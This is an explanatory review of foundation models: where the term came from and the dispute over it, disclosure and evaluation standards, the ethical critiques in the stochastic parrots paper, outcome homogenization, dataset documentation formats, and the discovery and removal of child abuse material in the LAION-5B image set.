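# Reporting and evaluation standards for foundation models, and the ethical concerns behind them

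## What a foundation model is and why its makers are asked to report on it

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on a broad range of data and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots are familiar examples; others work on images, speech or protein sequences. Many products can use the same model, so a defect in it can affect all of them, and the people who use those products usually can't inspect the model. Researchers, and more recently legislators, have responded with standards for what developers should disclose about their models and how they should test them and report the tests.

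In August 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They used it for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks", meaning the tasks the model ends up doing in products. More than a hundred people wrote the report, which came out as Stanford University launched its Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The report's examples were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, which work on language, and OpenAI's CLIP, which links images to text.

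Suppose a furniture shop wants software that sorts customers' e-mails into orders, questions and complaints. Before foundation models, staff would label several thousand e-mails by hand, and a programmer would train a small model on them that could only sort e-mails. A foundation model does most of its learning before the shop starts using it. The developer first trains it on a task that isn't useful in itself, a stage called pre-training. BERT's task was to guess a word missing from a sentence, such as "I like ___ sprouts". The original sentence supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything. This is called self-supervision, and it saves money because raw text is plentiful and labelling is expensive. A model that guesses well has learned a lot about how people write, including how they complain. The shop then adapts the model, either by training it a little further on some labelled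 e-mails (fine-tuning) or by describing the job in an instruction (a prompt).

None of these techniques was new in 2021, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged, but their scale was. The speed and memory of computer chips had grown about tenfold in four years, a network design called the Transformer made good use of the chips, and developers had far more data. This kind of pre-training, which was one specialty within language research before 2019, also became the basis for most other language research after BERT.

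### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues built their account on two ideas. One is emergence, which they define as a system's behaviour being "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". With machine learning, programmers stopped writing out the steps of a task and let the system infer them from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, they also stopped specifying which features of an image or sentence the system should use. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion. It could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, though nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it could. Such a model is hard to test because there is no specification to test it against.

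Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, thought this definition too loose and proposed a sharper one, a qualitative change that results from increasing a quantity, as when ice melts because the temperature rises. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for instance, appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size. This definition makes the testing problem worse, since a clean result on one model may not predict how its larger successor will behave. Steinhardt gave hacking as an example of an ability that might appear too fast for anyone to respond. In June 2026 the US president ordered agencies to set up classified tests for hacking ability (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026).

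Homogenization means that many applications come to depend on the same few models. It too had been building for decades. Engineers first shared learning algorithms across tasks, then network designs, and with foundation models they share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost all the leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models. An improvement to one of those models helps everything built on it, which is particularly useful in fields such as medicine or law, where data for a specific task is scarce. But a model's flaws can also affect everything built on it. If the shop's model misreads complaints written in some dialect, a bank and a hospital using the same model may well misread them too. Together, the two ideas raise the concern that developers are widely distributing models whose abilities and faults they cannot list.

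The word can also refer to outcomes, rather than models, becoming alike, which was the concern of *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (Blodgett and Madaio, 2021). The CRFM report had suggested using answers from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, to train a tool that gives students feedback. Blodgett and Madaio objected that forum answers are often poor teaching, and that the forum's culture drives away women and beginners. A single model used in many courses would bring these problems into all of them. Similarly, automated comments on essays may nudge students toward the writing style of the dominant culture. All this could happen, they argued, even if the models worked as described, so a developer that reported only error rates would miss it.

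Steinhardt added that shared models are slow to change because their enormous sets of training data are hard to replace, and because a good deal of infrastructure may already depend on a model by the time a problem is obvious.

### From data to deployment

Bommasani and colleagues described a chain of five stages. First, people create data, such as e-mails and photographs, nearly always for some purpose other than training a model. Curators then select and filter the data, since even the broadest crawl of the web involves choices. Next, the developer trains the model. Someone then adapts it, which for a real product means adding rules, filters and other software around it. Finally, a company deploys the product to the public. The chain therefore starts with the people whose words and pictures are used and ends with the people who get the product's benefits and harms.

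A different organisation may run each stage, and the answer to a question such as "is this model safe?" can differ between stages. For example, a model that can produce abusive text may be tolerable inside a product with a good filter. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the furniture shop did not see how the model was trained, so neither has all the information needed to judge its safety.

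"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models", the CRFM report, sums up its approach as "Think ecosystem, act model". The developer tests the model on measures that stand in for a representative set of likely uses and commits to documenting the results, much as suppliers of metals and plastics issue data sheets. A steelmaker can state the strength of its steel without knowing which bridge it will end up in. But a model, unlike steel, can show new properties when someone phrases a request differently, and the report concedes that nobody can fully assess a model's harms without knowing how people will deploy it.

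### The dispute over the name

*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes how choosing the word "foundation" took weeks and involved a tournament between candidates that included "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". "Large language model" was too narrow, since some of these models handle images or molecules. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happens after pre-training. "General-purpose model" conveyed the many uses but not that these models are unfinished and, like a foundation, must be built on to be useful. Bommasani and Liang also preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because one can speak of shaky foundations, and they thought the existing ones were shaky.

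Many readers took the name "foundation model" as a larger claim. The computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik did not object to training big general models and then fine-tuning them. But in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) read the name as a claim that language models could serve as the template for AI research as a whole. He called them "castles in the air" because they had learned language without perceiving or acting in a physical world. He also thought that AI researchers habitually over-invest in whatever is working, and that universities in particular should pursue a wider range of approaches.

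Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, were harsher. They called the name misleading and much of the report "magical thinking". They complained that it neglected linguistics, psychology and most of the rest of machine learning, overlooked how modest the practical impact had been so far, and would draw the whole field into the same narrow approach. Their best argument was that a foundation, in the ordinary sense of the word, must be reliable enough to build on. Programmers can build a word processor because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files with near-perfect reliability. GPT-3 lacked that reliability; when given a story about a thirsty person who mixes a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died.

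Others suspected that the term "foundation model" was a rebranding of large language models. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on such models. Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported the view that the new name gave them a clean slate. The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "don't" could be an answer to the workshop's questions about how to use them.

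In reply, Bommasani and Liang said that the name described the models' role in the applications built on them, and that they had never considered such models the foundation of AI. They cited models that already learned from images and video as a first step toward addressing Malik's problem. They granted that a new term could obscure older criticism, but argued that this one made the criticism more pressing, because a fault in a foundation is worse than a fault elsewhere.

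Five years on, the critics' doubts about ability have mostly not held up. Marcus and Davis called the models "lousy at arithmetic" and saw no natural way for them to consult databases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its researchers used AI agents to help find the company documents they needed. The point about operating systems has held up better. A programmer can look up what an operating system guarantees, but someone building on a foundation model often cannot find the equivalent, partly because nobody fully knows it and partly because developers do not publish what they do know.

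Lawmakers use different terms for these models. The European Parliament defined "foundation model" in its June 2023 draft of the AI Act, but *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) shows that the final text uses only "general-purpose AI", which is close to the phrase CRFM had rejected. The legal definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, covers models that competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can build into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". California's 2025 statute, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), kept "foundation model" and added "frontier model" for those whose training exceeds a set amount of computing. The American order of June 2026 uses "covered frontier model", a category that depends on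 hacking ability. Because these categories only partly overlap, a developer may have to report under one definition but not another.

### The case for reporting

Deep learning had made it normal for researchers to publish their code and data, but foundation models began to reverse this. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that OpenAI had given a limited group access to GPT-3 without releasing the model itself, and that most academics could not afford to train anything comparable. Studying a finished model from outside can reveal a bias, but is much less useful for finding where the bias came from or how to build a model without it.

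Disclosure has not improved since then, on the available measure. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. They had rewritten many of the criteria and added new companies in between, so the size of the drop should be treated with some caution, but they also found companies withholding facts that they used to publish. Training data, computing and how people use the models after release were among the least disclosed areas. Companies published plenty of test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can score well by having already seen the questions.

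Businesses further down the chain also have a stake in reporting. The furniture shop, for example, inherits the model's faults and cannot retrain it. The European Commission justifies compulsory documentation partly on the grounds that companies building on a model need it to fit the model into their systems and to meet their own legal duties. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher in the index, which suggests that paying customers can obtain some of this information themselves. But Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve reporting on many of the topics on which companies disclose least. California's legislature similarly found that voluntary reporting by developers was not reliably "consistent and sufficient".

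There is a decent case against asking the makers of foundation models to report on them, and the best evidence for it comes from social media, where companies have published transparency reports since Google's in 2010. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reviews that record. The platforms mostly chose which figures to publish and how to calculate them, and even a count of users depends on how a company handles duplicate accounts. Outsiders rarely had the access to check the figures, and some critics dismissed the reports as marketing that used up money better spent on fixing problems. The paper accepts many of these criticisms and concludes that someone other than the company should decide what goes in the reports, and that every company should give the same items and state its methods. This is supported by what happened when EU law required standard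 figures and X (formerly Twitter) had to reveal numbers it probably would not have volunteered. It had over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several others.

A standard can govern what a developer documents, how someone tests the model, or how the tester reports the test. People often confuse the three. For the shop's e-mail sorter, a documentation standard would require the developer to record which languages the training data contained and which uses the model is unfit for. A testing standard would specify which e-mails to try, what instruction to give the model, and what counts as sorting an e-mail correctly. A standard for reporting tests would require the developer to state the score, the test procedure, who ran the test, and whether the test e-mails were in the training data.

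A developer can test a model well but report the results badly, or the reverse. It might test a model on e-mails in twenty languages and publish only "94% correct", so the shop can't tell how well the model handles Polish. It might also describe in full detail a test that has nothing to do with sorting e-mails. The first problem seems to be the common one among large developers. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran an extensive range of tests on their main models but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

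## The ethical concerns: the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots and what followed

The best-known case against large language models came out in March 2021, five months before anyone called them foundation models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. GPT-3 was less than a year old, and Google already had a model with about nine times as many parameters. Most of the paper is about the data that go into the models, what the models cost and whom they harm, although it is famous for saying that language models handle words without any grasp of what they mean. The arguments about data, cost and harm would stand even if the models understood every word. They need separate treatment because the claim about meaning has held up much less well than they have.

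### Who pays for training

Bender and colleagues began with environmental harm. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The 284-tonne figure is a poor guide to ordinary training because the procedure included an automated search for the best network design. A single training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America.

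Bender and colleagues' main objection, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, was that the environmental harm fell partly on people whose languages the technology did not serve. Rising seas may cover the Maldives by 2100, and floods had just hit 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Money raised a similar problem, since by one estimate, improving English-to-German translation by a tenth of a point on the standard score took about $150,000 of extra computing, which few universities can afford. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to report energy use and training time alongside accuracy. They added that running a model for its users may eventually use far more energy than training it did, so a developer that published only the training figure could leave out most of the energy use.

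### Why more data did not mean more voices

Bender and colleagues explained why even a very large copy of the web doesn't represent everybody. Younger people and people in rich countries are online more. Some sites also have far more influence than others on what gets collected. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some groups off the big platforms, and web crawlers are less likely to find the sites they use instead, such as blogs where older people discuss age discrimination, because few other pages link to those sites.

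Then the curators filter what the crawler has found. For one widely used collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, they removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex and one is "twink", so the filter probably removed ordinary conversation from sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves, along with pornography. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled Wikipedia, a set of books and GPT-2's training text, but nobody measured what else this removed.

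Adding more text of the same kind only repeats the skew. But the evidence for that skew is mostly about who writes online. Bender and colleagues inferred from it that racist and sexist views are more common in the training data than in the population, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Gehman and colleagues came closest to a direct count, finding 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's data and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

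Views also change after training stops. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write up older cases. A model trained before these edits would keep the older framing, a problem that Bender and colleagues called "value-lock". They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

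### Bias, and why tests miss some of it

Language models learn the biases in their training text. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, collected many more cases, including tests by Abid and colleagues in which GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Weidinger and colleagues also explained that we should expect such biases by default, because developers train a language model to mirror its text as accurately as possible. A model that does this well on prejudiced text will produce prejudiced text.

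Removing the bias afterwards can be hard. A tool Amazon built to rank job applicants marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for such words, but the tool still ranked women lower because it had learned from Amazon's past hiring, and the company abandoned it.

Bender and colleagues thought that tests could reveal some of a model's biases but never all of them. Testers often rely on software that scores text for toxicity, and this software tends to give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group. Testers also have to decide in advance which groups to check. They usually start from the categories in American law, such as race and gender, and so could easily miss discrimination by caste. Weidinger and colleagues added that some bias shows only across many answers. For example, a model might write a hundred fantasy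 stories in which every villain is a man, and each story may still be unobjectionable on its own.

### Documentation debt

If no test can find every bias, someone should at least know what data the model was trained on. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt", adapted from programming, for what builds up when developers gather data without recording what they are, until the collection is too large to document afterwards. When problems later appear in the model, nobody can trace the cause, and the people harmed have no way to hold anyone to account. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start, using a format such as the datasheet, and collect only as much data as that budget covers.

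This rule would limit the size of the training data. Developers were finding that bigger models trained on more data did better, so following it would probably have meant weaker models, and there is little sign that the large companies did. Checking the paper's claims about data, cost and harm against a current model would require the information that Wan and colleagues found companies disclosing least. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has documentation debt in the strict sense, because it may keep careful records without publishing them.

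Bender and colleagues also wanted researchers to hold a "pre-mortem" before building anything, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. They rejected the excuse that a general model has too many uses for anyone to consider whom its errors might harm. A developer can still examine the likely uses, even if it can't foresee all of them.

### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before it came out, because Gebru had lost her job over it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces e-mails from both sides. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the team had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on making models efficient and reducing their bias. He also said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met certain conditions,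 and that the company had accepted this as her resignation. Gebru maintained that Google had fired her. In an e-mail sent shortly before her departure, she said that she had told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her superiors then ordered her to retract it, for reasons in a confidential document that her manager could only read aloud to her. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references and did mention efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it judged them insufficient. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a protest, according to a later article in MIT Technology Review (2020). Conference referees normally deal with complaints about missing research like Dean's,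 and the conference accepted the paper. The published version has four names on it instead of six, including one pseudonym.

### The claim about meaning

"Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" sums up an argument about language. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings. A language model, which Bender and colleagues defined as a system trained to predict words or characters from the text around them, is trained only on forms. They concluded that it has no access to meaning and can only be "haphazardly stitching together" forms that tend to occur together. Any sense in the result, they argued, comes from the reader, because people can't help imagining a speaker behind the words. Bender had made the same argument in an earlier paper with Koller. They imagined an octopus that listened in on telegrams between two islands, and thought it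 could not understand how to build a catapult.

Bender and colleagues attributed the models' high scores on tests of understanding to clues that the test writers had accidentally left in. The models did worse when researchers removed those clues. Bender and colleagues worried that the field was putting its effort into a dead end.

This explanation cannot account for what models do now. In 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the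 organisations behind Lean and its library as having "full confidence" in it. Fluent text might persuade a human reader that an unsound argument is sound, but it would not make the argument pass a proof checker, and there was no earlier proof for the model to repeat. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain this to people who thought he was insulting the models.

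Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. That affects how much credit the model deserves, but it does not support the description of the model as a stochastic parrot, since a system that stitched symbols together haphazardly would not have been much help to Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, which this one so far does not. They may be right about what mathematicians should want, but their objection concerns whether people understand the proof, so it does not bear on Bender and colleagues' claim about what the model understands.

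A better defence is that correct symbol manipulation achieves more in formal mathematics than in any other field, so a proof is weak evidence that a model knows what a coconut is. Another possible defence is that the argument was only ever about systems trained purely to predict text, whereas developers now also train models to follow instructions and answer accurately. In *Polly wants a better argument*, the blogger segyges considers this narrow reading and replies that people still use the argument to dismiss every language model, and that it fails even for models trained on text alone.

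I find the second half of that reply persuasive because of an experiment called Othello-GPT.

In that experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. So a system trained only to predict sequences can form something like a model of what the sequences are about.

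Bender and colleagues also tied meaning to intention, saying that a model's text has no "communicative intent" behind it. A proof can't settle whether a model means things the way a person does, but the evidence contradicts the claim that its output is stitched together haphazardly.

The paper's warning about readers doesn't depend on any of this. People assume that someone is accountable for the truth of fluent text, but when a model produced it, there may be no such person. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. A clumsier translation might have made them suspicious. More convincing text can also make deliberate misuse more effective. Researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which would let an extremist group fill a forum with invented members and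 make a recruit feel among friends.

### Two longer lists of harms

Two larger groups drew up broader lists later in 2021. In the CRFM report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote six chapters on society, covering inequity, misuse (chiefly disinformation), the environmental impact of computing, the legal consequences of machines that generate content, the economic effects of more capable models, and the "ethics of scale", which includes homogenization and the question of who has the power to build and deploy these models. Because a model's harms depend on how people deploy it, they wanted different standards for research and deployment, with warning labels on research models that were unfit for use and much stricter testing for models that affect people's lives. Such models were already in wide use, since Google's search engine, which had about four billion users, relied partly on BERT.

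Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, published the other list a year after Google objected to the parrots paper. It covers many of the same concerns, sorting 21 risks into six areas and describing how the harm in each comes about.

| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or abusive language in its training text | Defining a family as a married man and woman with children |
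| Information hazards | The model gives away private or dangerous information that it learned or inferred | Leaking someone's personal details |
| Misinformation | The model rates false or misleading statements as probable | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to do harm | Personalised scams, or code for cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction | People talk to the model and misjudge it | Trusting a humanlike chatbot with secrets |
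| Automation, access and environment | Products built on the model benefit some groups more than others | Loss of good jobs |

The middle column is the most useful because it suggests what a developer would have to report. Documenting the training data helps with the first row but does little about scams, which don't require a defect in the model. A more accurate model would be more useful to a fraudster. Weidinger and colleagues also warned that fixing one harm can worsen another. For example, measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups.

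They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and counted stereotyping as observed. They left out the working conditions of data labelers, most of the environmental impact of training, models that combine language with images, and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. They finished in the summer of 2021, so some of those years have now passed. Help with cyberattacks was one of the 21 risks they listed, five years before the American order of June 2026 singled out hacking ability for testing.

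### Outcome homogenization

When many organizations use the same model, they can cause a harm that nobody can see by looking at one product. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three wrongly reject the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or ten people out of 10,000. If all three use the same model in the same way, their mistakes coincide and all three wrongly reject the same 1,000 people out of 10,000, even though each employer's error rate is still 10%.

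Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this outcome homogenization and proposed a way to measure it. They take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, and divide it by the share one would expect if the failures were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates:

homogenization = observed rate of failure by everyone ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate *k*)

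A score of 1 means that shared failures are as common as expected by chance. In the example with one shared model, the score is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. The division separates whether the same people keep losing out from how accurate the models are.

The example is extreme, but the worry about hiring is realistic. About 700 companies, including more than 30 of the 100 largest in the United States, were using the hiring-software vendor HireVue. Human recruiters are biased too, but the bias varies between firms. Kline and colleagues found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview, so an applicant treated unfairly by one firm may do better at another. Employers can also lose out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse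 overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm taken alone.

Bommasani and colleagues first tested whether sharing training data produces homogenization, using German credit records and American census records. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally, though not always, failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so accuracy figures alone would not have shown the difference.

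The results for foundation models were mixed. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, adapting some from CLIP and training others from scratch. They expected the models that shared CLIP to have the most failures in common, but the ones trained from scratch did, possibly because they had seen only the celebrity photographs and had all picked up the same quirks. For both images and text, training a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model led to more homogenization than fine-tuning the whole model. It is therefore too simple to say that sharing a foundation model makes different systems fail the same people. The experiments were also small and used research data, and detecting necklaces is very different from choosing whom to interview.

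In the census data, Bommasani and colleagues found clear homogenization when they measured it for individuals, but almost none when they averaged over racial groups. A company's bias audit that compares error rates by race could therefore miss people whom every system fails. Finding these people in real hiring would require following the same applicants across employers, which a developer that tests only its own model cannot do.

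## Documenting training data: datasheets and the LAION-5B image set

Bender and colleagues recommended datasheets as a remedy for documentation debt. Gebru had helped to invent them three years earlier. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics. A company that makes capacitors supplies a sheet with each model's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so that an engineer can tell whether it suits a circuit. Machine learning had no standard equivalent for datasets. The paper lists more than fifty questions for a dataset's creators to answer, in seven groups that roughly follow the order of their work.

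The table gives one question from each group, with answers from the datasheet in the appendix to *LAION-5B*. The paper introduced an open set of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, which the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022.

| Group | Sample question | LAION's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who funded the dataset? | Hugging Face and Stability AI, two AI companies |
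| Composition | Might any of the data offend or upset people? | Yes, some of it is sexually explicit, racist or abusive |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent? | Website owners did, by allowing crawlers; people in the photographs may not have |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators save the raw data? | No |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | Finished products, and military or surveillance work |
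| Distribution | What licence applies? | An open licence for the links and descriptions; LAION doesn't own the images |
| Maintenance | Will the creators update the dataset? | No, but they will remove particular items on request |

Dataset creators should read all the questions before collecting data, because an awkward question may change what they decide to collect. They answer the questions on composition and collection once they have the data, and those on distribution before they release it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed having software fill in the datasheet, because they wanted creators to stop and think.

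Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread these through the other groups. They also dropped questions about regulatory compliance on lawyers' advice and asked for relevant facts instead. A company can supply these facts without making a legal judgement, but none of the remaining questions is directly about whether the data include anything illegal.

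Gebru and colleagues were clear that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The dataset's creators write the datasheet themselves, and nobody has to check it.

### Data statements and Data Cards

In the same year, Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* proposed a format for documenting language data. It adds detail about the people who wrote and labelled the text, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. Dataset creators also have to name the exact variety of language, such as Cantonese written in traditional characters by Hong Kong writers who also speak Mandarin. Surveys of two conferences had found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

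The labellers matter because many labels are opinions. Bender and Friedman wrote an example statement for about 19,000 tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. The researchers who collected the tweets had found them partly through search terms from feminist Facebook groups, and had picked expert labellers for their attitudes to feminism. A filter trained on these labels would learn the labellers' idea of hate speech. That idea may be a good one, but a company installing the filter should know who the labellers were and how they were chosen.

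Bender and Friedman also wanted every paper that uses a dataset to include a summary of 60 to 100 words, so that the information isn't confined to the original paper. If nobody knows who wrote text taken from the web, the dataset's creators should say so. The format has since grown. The version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) has sections on limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance, so it now includes much of the same information as a datasheet.

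Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), working at Google, were more concerned in *Data Cards* with whether readers could understand the documentation. People in their studies complained that documents meant to make data transparent were opaque. A Data Card covers 31 themes at up to three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, for example, the first level records whether the dataset has any. The second lists them and says whether the team collected them intentionally. The third explains why the team included them and how they might affect the dataset's use. Teams found the third level hardest to write, but it was the one that helped readers assess risk.

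Pushkarna and colleagues also observed how people use such forms, which is probably their most useful contribution. They worked with 12 teams to make 22 cards. Teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset, including its errors, instead of starting from the blank template. When they weren't sure of an answer, they wrote "N/A". The company later had reviewers grade cards on five qualities, from "poor" to "outstanding", which would catch a vague card but not necessarily a false one. Cards can still prompt useful discussion. When one showed that nearly 40% of the labels for people's apparent age were "unknown", the reviewers asked why.

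### How LAION built and described its set

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages containing more than 50 billion images. Its software collected each image's link and "alt text", the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the image. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, to score how well each image matched its alt text, with 1 as the highest possible score. LAION kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This left 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion in no clear language. The filter could remove images with unrelated captions, but illegal images could still pass if their captions matched.

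LAION also ran a detector that gave each image a probability of being "unsafe", which mostly meant pornographic. LAION removed some images but kept many others with their scores attached, so that researchers could study them or filter them out. The set contains only links to the images and information about them, so anyone training a model on it must first download the images.

LAION acknowledged much of this in the datasheet. It wrote that its safety tags were imperfect and that nobody should put a model trained on the unfiltered set into a product. But elsewhere in the same appendix, it wrote that the tags gave confidence that an image generator trained on the data would not be "unexpectedly unsafe". An ethics office at the University of Washington had said that the project needed no review, partly because the data were public, and the conference's ethics reviewers had found no serious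 issues.

None of the datasheet's 59 answers mentions child sexual abuse material, though LAION knew of the risk. In its later statement, LAION (2023) pointed to filters for such material that it had described in 2021. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 message from LAION's lead engineer, who said the team had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

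Companies largely ignored the warning about products. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* reports that the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were both trained partly on LAION-5B.

### What the Stanford Internet Observatory found

David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking the set for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in about September 2023 after an outside tip. Searching for or viewing such material is a crime in the United States, even for most researchers, so he combined several methods that didn't involve looking at the images. He described them in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) and explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

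Thiel first took the links that LAION's own detector had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the set for images similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. To find abuse images not yet on any list, he used a detector from the child-safety organisation Thorn, and the Canadian centre examined its top results. Finally, he compared exact fingerprints already stored with the dataset against a list from the American centre for missing and exploited children.

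The report's abstract refers to "many hundreds of instances" of known material. 404 Media, which saw the report before publication, gave the totals as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The confirmed instances were about 0.00002% of the set. Thiel thought these figures were too low because about 30% of the links he checked were dead. His gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

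The effect of these images on the models is harder to determine. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two without having been trained on any images of abuse. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, which is more cautious than its title, said that the abuse images probably still had some influence, particularly where the same victim's picture appeared repeatedly.

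LAION took the set down on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication date. It could not remove other people's copies or the models trained on the set. Thiel, who thought the models caused most of the harm, told Hendrix he knew of none that had been withdrawn. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reported that the observatory wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it.

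### The cleaned release

If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have identified them by comparing the old and new versions of the set. LAION (2024) avoided this by also removing tens of millions of other links from the new version, Re-LAION-5B, which it released on 30 August. The first edition left out images that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption, about 1% of the set. A stricter edition left out about 3%, including most of the pornography. LAION put the new total at 5.53 billion pairs, which is lower than those percentages imply.

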